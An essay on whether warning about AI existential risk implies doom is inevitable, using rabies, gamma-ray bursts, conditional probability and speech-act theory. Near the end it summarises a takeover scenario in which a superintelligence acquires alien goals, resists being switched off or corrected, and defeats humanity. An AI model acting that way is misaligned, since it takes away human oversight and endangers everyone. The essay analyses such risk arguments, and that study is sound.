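# Does warning about the dangers of AI imply that doom is inevitable?

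## Serious, likely and unpreventable are three different claims

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from people. People informally call either outcome "doom". Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans, individually and collectively, at almost every mental task. According to AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, many AI researchers, engineers and policy analysts take the possibility seriously, and so do heads of AI companies. The page was written by a team of specialists and volunteers who want future AI to turn out well for people.

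Critics often call such people "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. Anyone who takes the word at face value will suppose that a doomer thinks the end is coming and nobody can stop it. That reading runs together three claims, and it is quite possible to believe one of them without the other two:

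- The risk is *serious*: the harm would be very great, and the chance of it is not small enough to ignore.
- The harm is *likely*: it will probably happen, all things considered, including whatever people do about it.
- The harm is *unpreventable*: no action open to people would make it much less likely.

"Inevitable" is a stronger word than any of these, because it means both practically certain and unpreventable.

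A warning about AI can describe a grave danger without claiming that it is inevitable. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. They offer these scenarios as "possibilities that we can work to avoid", say that they are not presenting them as inevitable, and hope that publishing them will build support for preventive measures. Grave dangers are often preventable, so the severity of these scenarios is no reason to suspect that the authors are only being polite. This is easiest to see in examples from outside AI.

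### Rabies and gamma-ray bursts

Rabies is about as deadly as a disease can be. The virus has to travel to the brain before it causes symptoms, which takes weeks to months, and once symptoms appear doctors have almost nothing to offer. The *Susruta Samhita*, an Indian medical text from around the first millennium BCE, already called a patient with symptoms "doomed". *A One Medicine Mission for an Effective Rabies Therapy* (Knobel, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) reports around 30 well-documented survivors among an estimated 3 million human cases since the 1970s, or one in 100,000, and most of the survivors had severe neurological damage. In 2004 doctors in Milwaukee put a patient into a therapeutic coma and she recovered, which raised hopes, but attempts to repeat the treatment have failed at least 53 times. *Rabies* (Wallace and Shlim, 2026), a chapter of the US government's handbook for travel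 medicine, still reports no known evidence-based treatment.

Before symptoms start, however, someone who has been bitten can have the wound cleaned and receive antibodies and a series of four or five vaccine doses. *About Rabies*, from the CDC, the US public-health agency, puts the effectiveness of this care at nearly 100%. Without prompt care, the infection is almost always fatal, so rabies is both deadly and preventable. A doctor who tells a patient "without the vaccine you will die" is not predicting the patient's death, because the patient can still get the vaccine.

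Rabies also shows that a harm can be preventable and still be almost certain to happen to someone. WHO's *Rabies* describes the disease as "entirely avoidable" and reports that it kills tens of thousands of people every year. The CDC puts the number at 70,000. Knobel and colleagues estimate about 59,000 deaths from dog bites alone, with a wide margin (29,000 to 159,000) because the countries with the most rabies keep the poorest records. It is reasonable to expect that rabies will kill more than ten thousand people next year, and to believe that proper care could save nearly all of them.

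Care often doesn't reach them because the vaccine is hard to get in many places, and sometimes it comes late. There is also too little money to vaccinate the dogs. *Two Decades of Human Rabies in Brazil* (2025) covers 57 confirmed cases between 2007 and 2025. Only 17 of the patients are recorded as having received preventive care, and 27 received none. Symptoms took an average of 38.6 days to appear. Patients who received care got it after an average of 30.6 days, and seven were vaccinated only once they were already ill. Most of these people had weeks in which something could have been done. In the United States, around 100,000 people a year are vaccinated after a possible exposure, and fewer than 10 die of rabies. For an American, then, death from rabies is serious, preventable and very unlikely.

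A nearby gamma-ray burst has the opposite profile. These bursts are jets of radiation from collapsing stars or merging neutron stars. Most of the damage to life would come from chemistry in the upper atmosphere. The gamma rays would split nitrogen molecules, and the nitrogen would form nitric oxide, which destroys ozone. Harmful ultraviolet light from the Sun would then reach the surface for up to a decade. In *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy*, Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026) think the resulting extinction would rank with the five largest since complex life spread across the Earth.

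A lethal gamma-ray burst is also extremely improbable in any period that people plan for. *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe* (Piran and Jimenez, 2014) estimates a 50% chance that one struck during the last 500 million years, or about one in seven million per century at a constant rate. *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* (Finke and Razzaque, 2024) proposes an additional population of bursts with unusually narrow jets, and estimates that one bright enough to cause a mass extinction occurs every 500 million years, or one in five million per century. The proposal relies heavily on a single very bright burst seen in 2022, and the paper estimates that confirming it would take a century or more. The second estimate is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be too low by several orders of magnitude to change the conclusion.

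A gamma-ray burst close enough to harm life on Earth is very unlikely, but it would be unpreventable. People cannot stop a star from collapsing, and since gamma rays travel at the speed of light, no signal could outrun them to give warning.

Whether a danger is preventable depends on which event we mean. Nobody can control the burst, but people may be able to prevent human extinction after it. Sade and colleagues point out that water and earth block ultraviolet light, so people who took shelter and secured a food supply would presumably improve their chances. Similarly, how likely a burst is depends on the period we consider. Sade and colleagues put the chance of at least one such burst at 50% over 500 million years and 90% over 5 billion. Over a long enough period, a negligible risk becomes a near-certainty without becoming any harder to prevent.

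An event can also be likely or unpreventable without being serious. Catching a cold in the next few years is likely but not serious. Tomorrow's sunset is certain and unpreventable, but harmless.

### How two people can mean different things by 28.5%

Warnings about AI often contain an "if", which conditional probability can express. P(D|B), the probability of D given B, is how likely D is if B happens. It can be very different from P(D), the overall probability of D. For example, death from rabies is close to certain once symptoms appear. But a randomly chosen American will almost surely never have the symptoms, so their chance of dying from rabies is less than one in 30 million a year.

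Let D be doom and let B be the event that someone builds superintelligence. Either B happens or it doesn't, so the overall probability of doom is

$$P(D) = P(D|B)\,P(B) + P(D|\text{not }B)\,P(\text{not }B)$$

The probability of doom, P(D), is the risk if superintelligence arrives plus the risk if it doesn't, each weighted by how likely that situation is. If we assume for simplicity that doom can come only through superintelligence, then P(D|not B) is zero and P(D) is just P(D|B) times P(B).

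Suppose three speakers estimate the danger of superintelligence differently. Ruth thinks it would almost certainly kill everyone if built (0.95), but that people probably won't build it (0.3 that they will). Sam thinks people will almost certainly build it (0.95), but that it will probably go well (0.3 for doom). Tess agrees with Ruth about how dangerous it would be (0.95) and is even surer than Sam that people will build it (0.99). The last two columns below split each speaker's estimated chance that humanity survives by how that comes about.

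| Speaker | P(D given B) | P(B) | P(D) | Survival because nobody builds it | Survival although someone builds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.95 | 0.30 | 28.5% | 70% | 1.5% |
| Sam | 0.30 | 0.95 | 28.5% | 5% | 66.5% |
| Tess | 0.95 | 0.99 | 94% | 1% | 5% |

Ruth and Sam give the same estimate, 28.5%, but disagree about almost everything behind it. Nearly all of Ruth's hope lies in not building superintelligence, and nearly all of Sam's lies in building it safely. If a company credibly announced that it had built superintelligence, Ruth's estimate would rise to 95%, while Sam's would rise only to 30%. Ruth and Tess hold exactly the same opinion of the technology, though Ruth looks like an optimist and Tess a pessimist. They differ only on whether people will build it. If Ruth came to accept the "unstoppable" premise, that superintelligence will be built whatever anyone does, she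 would be slightly more pessimistic than Tess.

(The formula does not by itself tell anyone what to work on. Halving P(B) and halving P(D|B) both halve the product, for Ruth as much as for Sam. What matters is how far a given amount of effort would shift each factor, and that is a separate judgement.)

Setting P(D|not B) to zero is a simplification, and some people in the field would reject it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that AI of roughly human ability could threaten humanity by sheer numbers, if millions of such systems ran large parts of the economy and the weapons. If the risk without superintelligence is 2%, Ruth's figure rises to 29.9% and Sam's to 28.6%. The two figures no longer match exactly, but this changes nothing important.

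The same three philosophers give a more detailed version of this calculation, in which humanity survives if at least one of four safeguards works. Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (which they call a technical plateau), or humanity may ban the research (a cultural plateau). If neither happens, the powerful systems may have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the ones that would. Doom requires all four safeguards to fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. If each safeguard has a 10% chance of working, the probability of doom is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. It falls to 6.25% if each has a 50% chance, and to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

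Two of their invented characters closely resemble Sam and Ruth. An "alignment fan", who trusts mainly in giving AI the right goals, puts the chance of doom at 21.6%. A "cultural plateau fan", who trusts a ban more than any other safeguard, puts it at 47.88%. If the two plateaus are grouped as "not built" and the other two safeguards as "built, but people survive", the alignment fan's figures imply a 0.72 chance that extremely powerful AI is built and a 0.30 chance of doom if it is. The cultural plateau fan's figures imply 0.665 and 0.72. Their views on whether such AI will be built are fairly close, and most of their disagreement is about what happens afterwards, which the overall percentages don't show. Cappelen and colleagues go on to argue that someone who counts on a ban should use AI accidents to win support for one, while someone who counts on oversight should invest in monitoring.

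Their four-way split also shows that some ways of surviving depend on people's actions much more than others, which the simple formula hides. They write that a technical plateau would require very little of anyone, since people would survive by luck if the science turned out to be too hard. A ban takes a decision and a great deal of effort to enforce. Ruth's 70% for "nobody builds it" could come from either source or from a mixture. The more of it comes from a ban, the more she thinks the outcome depends on what people do. So someone who knows both of her numbers still doesn't know whether she thinks doom is *preventable*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly breaks the risk down into the chance that transformative AI arrives, the chance that it takes over, and the chances that it then proves badly aligned or resists correction. These are also probabilities of events, so they don't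 show what people could change.

### Can be prevented, will be prevented

That question is how much difference the best response would make. Preventability can be defined as a gap:

$$\text{Preventability} = P(D|\text{no response}) - P(D|\text{best available response})$$

For someone with a rabies infection that has not yet caused symptoms, the risk of death is close to 1 without care and close to 0 with prompt care, so the gap is close to 1. Once symptoms begin, both risks are close to 1 and the gap is close to 0. For a gamma-ray burst striking Earth this century, both risks are about one in several million and the gap is zero. A small gap can therefore go with a high risk or a low one, and an outcome should be called "inevitable" only when the gap is small and the risk is near 1. The rabies case also shows that a preventable outcome can become unpreventable, sometimes within weeks.

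Tess's 94% is compatible with different views about how preventable doom is. In the example, doom cannot happen unless someone builds superintelligence. If people can refrain from building it, the best available response reduces the risk to zero, and the gap is at least 94 percentage points. Tess would then hold that doom is very likely and also entirely preventable, just as one can hold that tens of thousands of people will die of an avoidable disease next year. If she thinks nobody could bring about such restraint, it isn't an available response, and the gap shrinks to whatever safety work could take off the 0.95.

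Whether a preventive measure is "available" depends on who would have to take it. A patient may be able to get a vaccine, but Tess can't stop AI development by herself. Only governments and companies acting together could stop it, if anyone can. Someone can therefore believe that people could prevent a disaster and still sound hopeless when talking about whether she could prevent it herself.

"Can be prevented" is a claim about the size of the gap. "Will be prevented" is a forecast of what people will actually do. A toy calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose people either make the best response, with probability q, or make none at all. The overall risk is then

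$$P(D) = q \cdot P(D|\text{best response}) + (1-q)\cdot P(D|\text{no response})$$

Two people can both say "we're probably doomed" and disagree about how much our response matters. The first might put the risk at 95% with no response and 5% with the best one, and see only a 10% chance of the best response. The second might put the risk at 90% with no response and 82% with the best one, and see a 50% chance of the best response. Both arrive at an overall risk of 86%. The first has a low opinion of human institutions but thinks nearly all of the danger is avoidable. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of the best response would lower the risk by nine points on the first view and by less than one on the second, so only the second person thinks the response hardly matters.

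Real responses come in degrees, and nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI. Still, the simplified example shows that "she thinks nothing can be done" doesn't follow from "she thinks it will probably happen", however high the probability.

### What "doomer" and "p(doom)" mean

AISafety.info distinguishes three beliefs that the word "doomer" can refer to. The first is that extinction caused by AI is *plausible* enough to justify attention and some sacrifices to prevent it. The second is that it is *highly probable*. People who hold this view, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), generally expect efforts to avoid extinction to fail but think they are worth making anyway. The third is that extinction is *inevitable* and not even worth trying to prevent. This fatalism is familiar from arguments about climate change, but AISafety.info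 says it is uncommon in the case of AI. The organisation cites no survey for this and is hardly neutral about the people it describes, so the remark is best treated as informed testimony about a community its writers know well.

Going from "plausible" to "probable" only raises the estimated chance of doom, but going from "probable" to "inevitable" adds a claim about what people are able to do. AISafety.info's wording also adds advice not to bother trying. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 15% and believes no policy could change it doesn't fit any of the three beliefs. Ruth, who thinks superintelligence would be lethal but that people will probably have the sense not to build it, doesn't fit the list well either.

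Rob Bensinger has proposed replacements for the label "doomer". He calls a person whose probability is below 2% an "AGI risk fractionalist", from 2 to 20% "AGI-wary", from 20 to 80% "AGI-alarmed" and above 80% "AGI-grim". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) These terms are clearer than "doomer", but they sort people only by likelihood, so Ruth and Sam are both "AGI-alarmed". Bensinger has separate words for people's views on whether and when to build AGI, which suggests that he saw this limitation.

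The bands sort p(doom), a person's subjective probability that AI will cause doom. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it to saying that a team has a 20% chance of winning a match against opponents it has never played. Such a figure reports a degree of confidence that someone might bet on, without claiming a track record or a formal model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds no standard method for calculating p(doom), and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Still, stating a number exposes disagreements that adjectives hide. When asked for her p(doom), Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist. The interviewer asked whether that meant zero, and she said it was more like 15%.

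The word "doom" in p(doom) causes misunderstanding because in ordinary English a doomed person has no way out. AISafety.info explains that p(doom) is the probability that a catastrophe happens, not the probability that one is inevitable. The second probability can't be larger than the first, because anything inevitable will happen, but it may be much smaller. For example, a person could put the chance of catastrophe at 60% and the chance that no human action could have averted it at 2%.

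People also disagree about what p(doom) should assume. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists among its possible meanings the chance that everyone dies soon after superintelligence arrives, assuming it does arrive. In the notation above, that is P(D|B) rather than P(D), so Ruth could truthfully answer "what's your p(doom)?" with either 28.5% or 95%.

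## The case that a warning is a conditional claim

People usually warn of something in the hope that it won't happen. A parent who shouts "you'll fall!" at a child on a wall hopes to be wrong, and nobody calls the parent a fatalist. The best defence of people who warn about AI builds on this. On this view, a warning is normally a conditional risk claim, meaning a claim about what happens if something else happens first. Whoever gives the warning normally assumes that people can still affect whether that first thing, the antecedent, happens.

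### What people do when they warn

Philosophers of language classify warning as a speech act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines speech acts, to a first approximation, as the things a person can do by saying that they are doing them. For example, a person can resign by saying "I resign" but can't convince someone by saying "I convince you." The entry's opening list of speech acts includes warnings and predictions as separate items, but that alone doesn't show much, because one utterance can be both.

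In *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, Searle and Vanderveken (1985) offer a more useful distinction, between the force of a simple speech act and its content. "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" have the same content, but the first is typically a prediction and the second an order. In the same way, "you'll fall" is a prediction if a bored onlooker mutters it and a warning if the parent shouts it. Searle and Vanderveken write that a speaker who warns someone of a danger also commits herself to asserting that the danger exists. This is a much weaker commitment than "you will be harmed", since the child on the wall is in danger even if somebody is about to catch her.

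In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle distinguishes categorical warnings, such as "a storm is coming", from hypothetical ones of the form "if you do not do X, Y will happen", and suggests that most warnings are probably hypothetical. He says this in passing and offers no count, but it is plausible, because many warnings imply a condition without stating it. "That plate is hot" is a warning because you will burn yourself if you touch it.

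The conditional form also explains why warnings seem to offer a way out. Taken strictly, "if you don't get the vaccine, you will die" leaves open what happens to people who do get it, but listeners assume that the vaccine would save them. Linguists call this inference conditional perfection. A doctor who gave this warning knowing that the vaccine was useless would badly mislead her patient without saying anything false. Likewise, anyone who hears "if we build superintelligence, we die" will gather that people survive if they don't build it. Listeners are entitled to infer this unless the speaker adds "and if we don't build it, something else will kill us".

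Kevin Donaghy, a computer scientist, argues in *Recognizing Advice, Warnings, Promises and Threats* that an imperative utterance typically belongs to a practical argument, one whose conclusion is something to do. The structure of that argument determines whether the utterance counts as advice, a request or a warning. "Don't drink that!" might rest on the premises that the bottle contains poison and that you want to live. Similarly, a warning about superintelligence rests on the premises that it would kill everyone and that people want to live, and concludes that they should not build it, at least until they know how to build it safely. It would be odd to offer people this argument while believing that none of them could act on its conclusion.

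Warning people about something they can't avoid is odd but not impossible, and experts on speech acts only partly support the view that a warning implies the danger can be avoided. In 1969 Searle compared warning to advising and doubted that it is necessarily an attempt to get the hearer to take evasive action. Searle and Vanderveken later listed "warn" among the directives, the speech acts by which a speaker tries to get the hearer to do something. *Threats, Warnings, and Assertions* takes an intermediate position, on which an unconditional warning is generally a kind of assertion and a conditional one is best explained as a combination of several speech acts. Much of this disagreement probably comes from English grammar, which lets us warn somebody *to* do something and also warn somebody *that* something is the case. Someone who warns people to stop assumes that they can, but someone who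 warns them that something is coming assumes less, and someone who only wants to be able to say "I told you so" may not assume they can do anything about it.

### Prophecies made in order to fail

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made the practical purpose of warnings central to his ethics of technology. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, he worried mainly about slow ecological catastrophe and biotechnology. In a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy and Faith*, he writes that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and that it would be the height of injustice to mock the alarmists afterwards because things turned out not to be so bad.

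The biblical story of Jonah is an old example of a conditional warning phrased as a flat prediction. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people believe him and repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is furious that his prophecy has failed. The king of Nineveh understood the prophecy better than Jonah did, because he treated it as depending on the city's behavior and set about changing that behavior.

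*Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains why Jonas gave gloomy forecasts so much attention. Jonas argued that because technology's effects now reach further than anyone can predict, and the existence of humanity may be at stake, the prophecy of doom should, as a rule of thumb, have priority over the prophecy of bliss. This rule rests on a moral axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. Jonas didn't think the forecasts were certain. He wanted a discipline of "hypothetical prediction" to work out what might happen, and held that knowledge of mere possibilities, though far too weak for firm predictions, is enough to show people what they stand to lose. He also thought that people must deliberately cultivate fear on behalf of future generations, because it doesn't come naturally, and he distinguished this from "idle pessimism".

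A person who follows Jonas's rule will therefore talk about catastrophe more than its probability alone would justify. If she spends all day on one scenario, that tells her listeners how bad she thinks it would be. It says very little about how likely she thinks it is. (Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who builds on Jonas, goes further and wants people to treat the catastrophe as certain, which is a different proposal.)

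An obvious objection to Jonas is that he makes prophecies of doom unfalsifiable. If disaster strikes, the prophets were right, and if it doesn't, they prevented it. The objection is fair against some prophets, and Searle and Vanderveken's distinction between a bet on a conditional and a conditional bet helps to show which ones. In their example of a bet on a conditional, someone stakes five dollars on the claim that a presidential candidate will win if he gets most of the electoral votes. One side collects the money, depending on whether the whole "if" statement is true. In their example of a conditional bet, someone puts five dollars on the Republicans, but only if the Democrats nominate Carter. If the Democrats nominate someone else, the bet is off and nobody pays.

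Warnings should be scored in the second way. Elementary logic has a conditional, the "material" conditional, that counts as true whenever its antecedent is false. On that reading a warner wins automatically if people heed her, which is absurdly generous. Imagine someone who sees a 10% chance that anyone builds superintelligence and a 30% chance of doom if they do. With B and D as before, the probability of the material conditional is

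$$P(\text{not }B\text{ or }D) = 1 - P(B)\,(1 - P(D|B)) = 1 - 0.1 \times 0.7 = 93\%$$

This person thinks superintelligence would probably turn out fine, so they aren't justified in saying "if anyone builds it, we die". Whether the warning is justified depends on P(D|B), the probability of doom if superintelligence is built, which here is 30%. The same probability would set fair odds for a conditional bet. Unlike someone who makes a conditional bet, a warner asserts something as soon as she speaks. But if nobody ever builds superintelligence, the outcome won't show whether she was right.

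So Jonas is correct about averted disasters, but his defence only protects an alarmist when people changed course. If the warning's condition was met, nobody took precautions and nothing bad happened, then the alarmist was wrong and deserves the mockery. When people do change course, we need another way to check the warning. Doctors can easily check a warning about rabies by looking at what happens to infected people who don't get the vaccine. We can't observe a second humanity that builds superintelligence while ours holds off, so a warning of extinction has to be judged on arguments and indirect evidence, which makes it harder to assess but not meaningless.

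Jonas's emphasis on purpose raises another problem, because someone who speaks to prevent something may be tempted to exaggerate. Jonas wondered whether an ecological crisis might call for a "new Machiavelli" or even for Plato's noble lie, a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Dinneen reads these remarks as warnings themselves, meant to get people to change voluntarily before circumstances force them to. Even on this charitable reading, a speaker's wish to avert doom shows only that she thinks it is worth trying, and the probability she states might still be inflated.

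### Where "necessarily" belongs

Some warnings are phrased so strongly that they seem to say doom is inevitable, such as "If anyone builds superintelligence, doom is inevitable." Whether this warning does say that depends on whether "inevitable" describes doom itself or only the step from building superintelligence to doom.

Let □ mean "it is necessary that". The sentence can then mean either of two things:

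$$\Box(A \rightarrow B) \qquad\text{or}\qquad A \rightarrow \Box B$$

In the formula on the left, the connection between A and B is necessary. Medieval logicians called this *necessitas consequentiae*, the necessity of the consequence (the whole if-then link). In the formula on the right, B itself is necessary once A is true. They called this *necessitas consequentis*, the necessity of the consequent (the "then" part alone). They needed the distinction to discuss God's foreknowledge. Necessarily, if God foresees that Peter will sin, Peter will sin, but it doesn't follow that Peter couldn't have refrained.

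For a more everyday case, suppose Tom is a bachelor. Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. But it isn't necessary that Tom is unmarried, because he could have married last spring. Two possible situations show why the inference fails in general. A and B are both true in the first and both false in the second. "If A then B" holds in both, so it is necessary as far as these two situations go. If we are actually in the first situation, B is true but not necessary, since it is false in the second. So even when A is true, it is a mistake to infer that B is necessary because "if A then B" is. When A is still undecided, the mistake is worse, because B may never happen.

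English wording makes this mistake easy. We say "if it's a square, it must have four sides", with "must" in the second half of the sentence, although we mean only that being a square guarantees having four sides. Similarly, when somebody says that if companies keep racing, catastrophe is inevitable, a listener may remember only that catastrophe is inevitable.

People who warn about superintelligence sometimes do mean the formula on the right. They think that once such a system exists, nobody will be able to switch it off or correct it, so people will no longer be able to change the outcome. Logic doesn't rule this out, but the claim needs evidence about the world, and it may well be true if that evidence is good. Even then, doom wouldn't be inevitable today. Rabies is a close parallel, because it is hopeless once symptoms appear but not for someone who was bitten this morning.

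To conclude that doom is necessary, one needs a further premise:

$$\Box(A \rightarrow B),\ \Box A \ \vdash\ \Box B$$

If one thing necessarily leads to another, and the first is inevitable, then the second is inevitable too. For AI, the extra premise is the "unstoppable" one, that superintelligence will be built whatever anyone does. Critics who hear "doom is inevitable" in a conditional warning have often added that premise themselves. Sometimes the speaker did believe it, and then the critics have understood her correctly.

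### Missing ifs in writing about AI

The best-known public warning about AI is not worded as a conditional. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

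The signatories gave no probability, but the word "mitigating" implies that people can reduce the risk, since it makes no sense to prioritize reducing a risk that nothing can reduce. The comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war fit this reading, because governments stockpile vaccines and negotiate arms treaties in the belief that these make some difference. The statement doesn't imply that people can reduce the risk by much, though. Someone who believed that the greatest possible effort would lower the risk of extinction only from 95% to 90% could have signed it honestly, and would hardly call doom preventable.

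The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide readership, has a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?" According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), Bostrom is asking whether creating a superintelligent AI is likely to create an existential risk. The question therefore assumes that somebody creates one, a condition that the phrase "default outcome" leaves unstated.

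The word "default" adds a second assumption, that nobody makes a special effort to change course. Bostrom spends much of the rest of the book on possible efforts of that kind. His question is therefore about P(D | someone builds it, no special effort), which can be far from the overall probability of doom. Suppose that superintelligence would lead to doom with 80% probability by default, but only 20% if people took serious precautions. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it, and a 50% chance of precautions if they do. The risk given that someone builds it is then 50%, and the overall risk is 25%. A person with these beliefs could say "the default outcome is very likely doom" and still expect humanity to survive.

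Summaries of the book easily lose both assumptions. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, keeps them in a formal reconstruction of the argument. His version of the thesis is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of a superintelligence explosion, and he notes separately that such an explosion is a serious possibility. Quillette (2024) outlines the argument in numbered steps, one of which reads "The default outcome is (very likely) doom". A careful reader can recover the condition from an earlier step, which begins "When it happens", but anyone who quotes the doom step alone will lose it. The outline also uses "very likely" in place of "plausible", which turns a claim about what could well happen into one about what probably will.

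AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deliberately put the "if" in their book's title. A warning also doesn't have to treat its conditional as certain. In *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false* (IABIED is short for the book's title), Kendiukhov (2025) argues that even a modest probability that the title is true would justify extraordinary precautions, given how much is at stake.

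### Warnings with no way out

Some warnings are plainly categorical, and we shouldn't reword them to include an "if". When a warning centre announces that a tsunami is on its way, the earthquake has already happened and the wave will arrive whatever anyone does. But the centre announces this so that people will run to high ground, which may prevent most of the deaths. The announcement is useful because it implies a conditional claim, "you will drown if you stay on the beach".

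This applies to the arrival of superintelligence, but not to doom itself. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is certain to arrive can warn of it as one warns of a tsunami, and urge people to spend the remaining time making it safe. But a categorical warning of human extinction leaves people no one to save, because it implies that everyone will die whatever they do.

It could probably still be a warning, in a weak sense. A nurse who says "this will hurt" just before an injection gives the patient a chance to brace himself, though no way to avoid the pain. An astronomer who discovered that a huge asteroid would hit tomorrow might tell people so that they could spend the day with their families. These cases support Searle's doubt about evasive action. At most, someone who gives a warning seems to assume that the hearer has some use for the information, and preventing the harm is only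 the most common use.

People also warn out of duty, when they don't expect anyone to listen. In the Book of Ezekiel, a watchman who sees an army coming is answerable for the deaths if he fails to blow his trumpet, but not if he blows it and people ignore him. An engineer who finds a crack in a dam might report it to managers who have ignored her last five reports, perhaps mainly so that she won't have kept silent. She expects the dam to fail because she expects the managers to do nothing. Yet she believes a repair would work, which is why their indifference makes her angry. By contrast, a doctor who tells a dying patient the truth because the patient has a right to it thinks that no treatment would help.

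Someone who warns of doom from AI could resemble the engineer or the doctor. The argument from speech acts makes the engineer the more natural guess, especially when the speaker asks for something specific, such as a treaty or a halt to certain research. It also shows that "she warns of doom, so she thinks it is inevitable" is a bad inference. But it doesn't show how likely a particular speaker thinks the warning's condition is to be met. Ruth and Tess, the two imaginary speakers, both put the chance of doom at 95% if someone builds superintelligence. They could sincerely give the same warning in the same words, although Ruth thinks people will probably hold back and Tess is 99% sure that they won't. To find out whether Tess thinks doom is inevitable, we would have to ask her whether anyone could stop people from building superintelligence, and whether anything could make it safe if they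 built it.

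## The case that some warnings amount to calling doom inevitable

Some people who warn that "if A happens, we die" have also said, in an interview or an old essay, that they expect A to happen. Critics argue that listeners are entitled to put the two statements together and conclude that the speaker expects us to die, even though the warning itself was conditional.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose she has a doubt u about the conditional, so that P(D|B) = 1 − u, and a doubt v about its antecedent, so that P(B) = 1 − v. Then

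$$P(D) \ge (1-u)(1-v) \ge 1-u-v$$

Her doubt about doom can't be larger than the sum of the two doubts. If each is 5%, she has to put doom at 90% or more. She should therefore think it very likely that superintelligence will kill everyone, though she may truthfully say that she only warned about what would happen *if* someone built it.

Someone can bet on doom at 90% without claiming that it is inevitable. The engineer with the cracked dam would also bet on its failure, although she believes a repair would work. The critics' argument therefore shows that the speaker expects doom. To show that the speaker thinks doom is inevitable, the critics also have to show that the speaker thinks nobody can change course.

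Being very confident that superintelligence would cause doom actually makes this harder to show. If P(D|B) is 0.99 and doom can come only through superintelligence, then P(D) almost equals P(B), and humanity's survival depends almost entirely on whether people decide to build it. For Sam, who put P(D|B) at 0.3, much less depends on that decision. So someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence would be lethal has to think that the choice of whether to build it matters enormously, unless she also thinks that nobody really has that choice.

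### A claim with two conditions

The book that critics usually have in mind is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. Their thesis is that if any company or group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security).

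The reference to current techniques comes from the book's main argument. Companies grow a modern AI system rather than design it part by part. They feed it huge amounts of text while an automatic process adjusts the numbers inside it, and nobody understands how those numbers produce what the system does. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can choose its goals either. They expect a sufficiently intelligent system to end up with goals only loosely related to its training, to have no use for people in pursuing them, and to win any conflict that follows. If people understood these systems better, the first step of this argument might no longer hold. Yudkowsky still thinks it is possible in principle to give a superintelligence human values, and he would like humanity to have such a superintelligence eventually.

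The title leaves this condition out. In *Book Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz restores the missing words in brackets and says that he would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees. MIRI's own public statement keeps the condition and makes a slightly milder claim than "everyone will die". It says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

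Dropping the condition can change the probability of doom a good deal. Suppose a reader is 99% sure of the thesis about current methods. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that whoever builds superintelligence will understand it far better than anyone does now, which would cut the risk to 20%. Her probability of doom if someone builds it is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 75%. She therefore sees about a one in four chance that the title, read literally, is false, despite being 99% sure of the thesis.

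The book is much less definite about whether anyone will build superhuman AI than about what happens if someone does. As AI Frontiers presents the argument, the outcome of building it is the one easy prediction about a future that is otherwise hard to foresee. The book's own description gives companies "a good chance" of succeeding within years or decades.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and reconstructed its argument in three premises: superintelligence "will inevitably come", any AI smarter than every human will inevitably try to eliminate us, and people can do nothing about it "aside from not building superintelligence in the first place". The first premise makes the exception in the third pointless, because people can't refrain from building something that will inevitably come. In *More Reactions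 to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz replaces the first premise with the claim that superintelligence is a real possibility and could happen soon. His version is preferable because it lets the book recommend not building superintelligence without contradicting itself.

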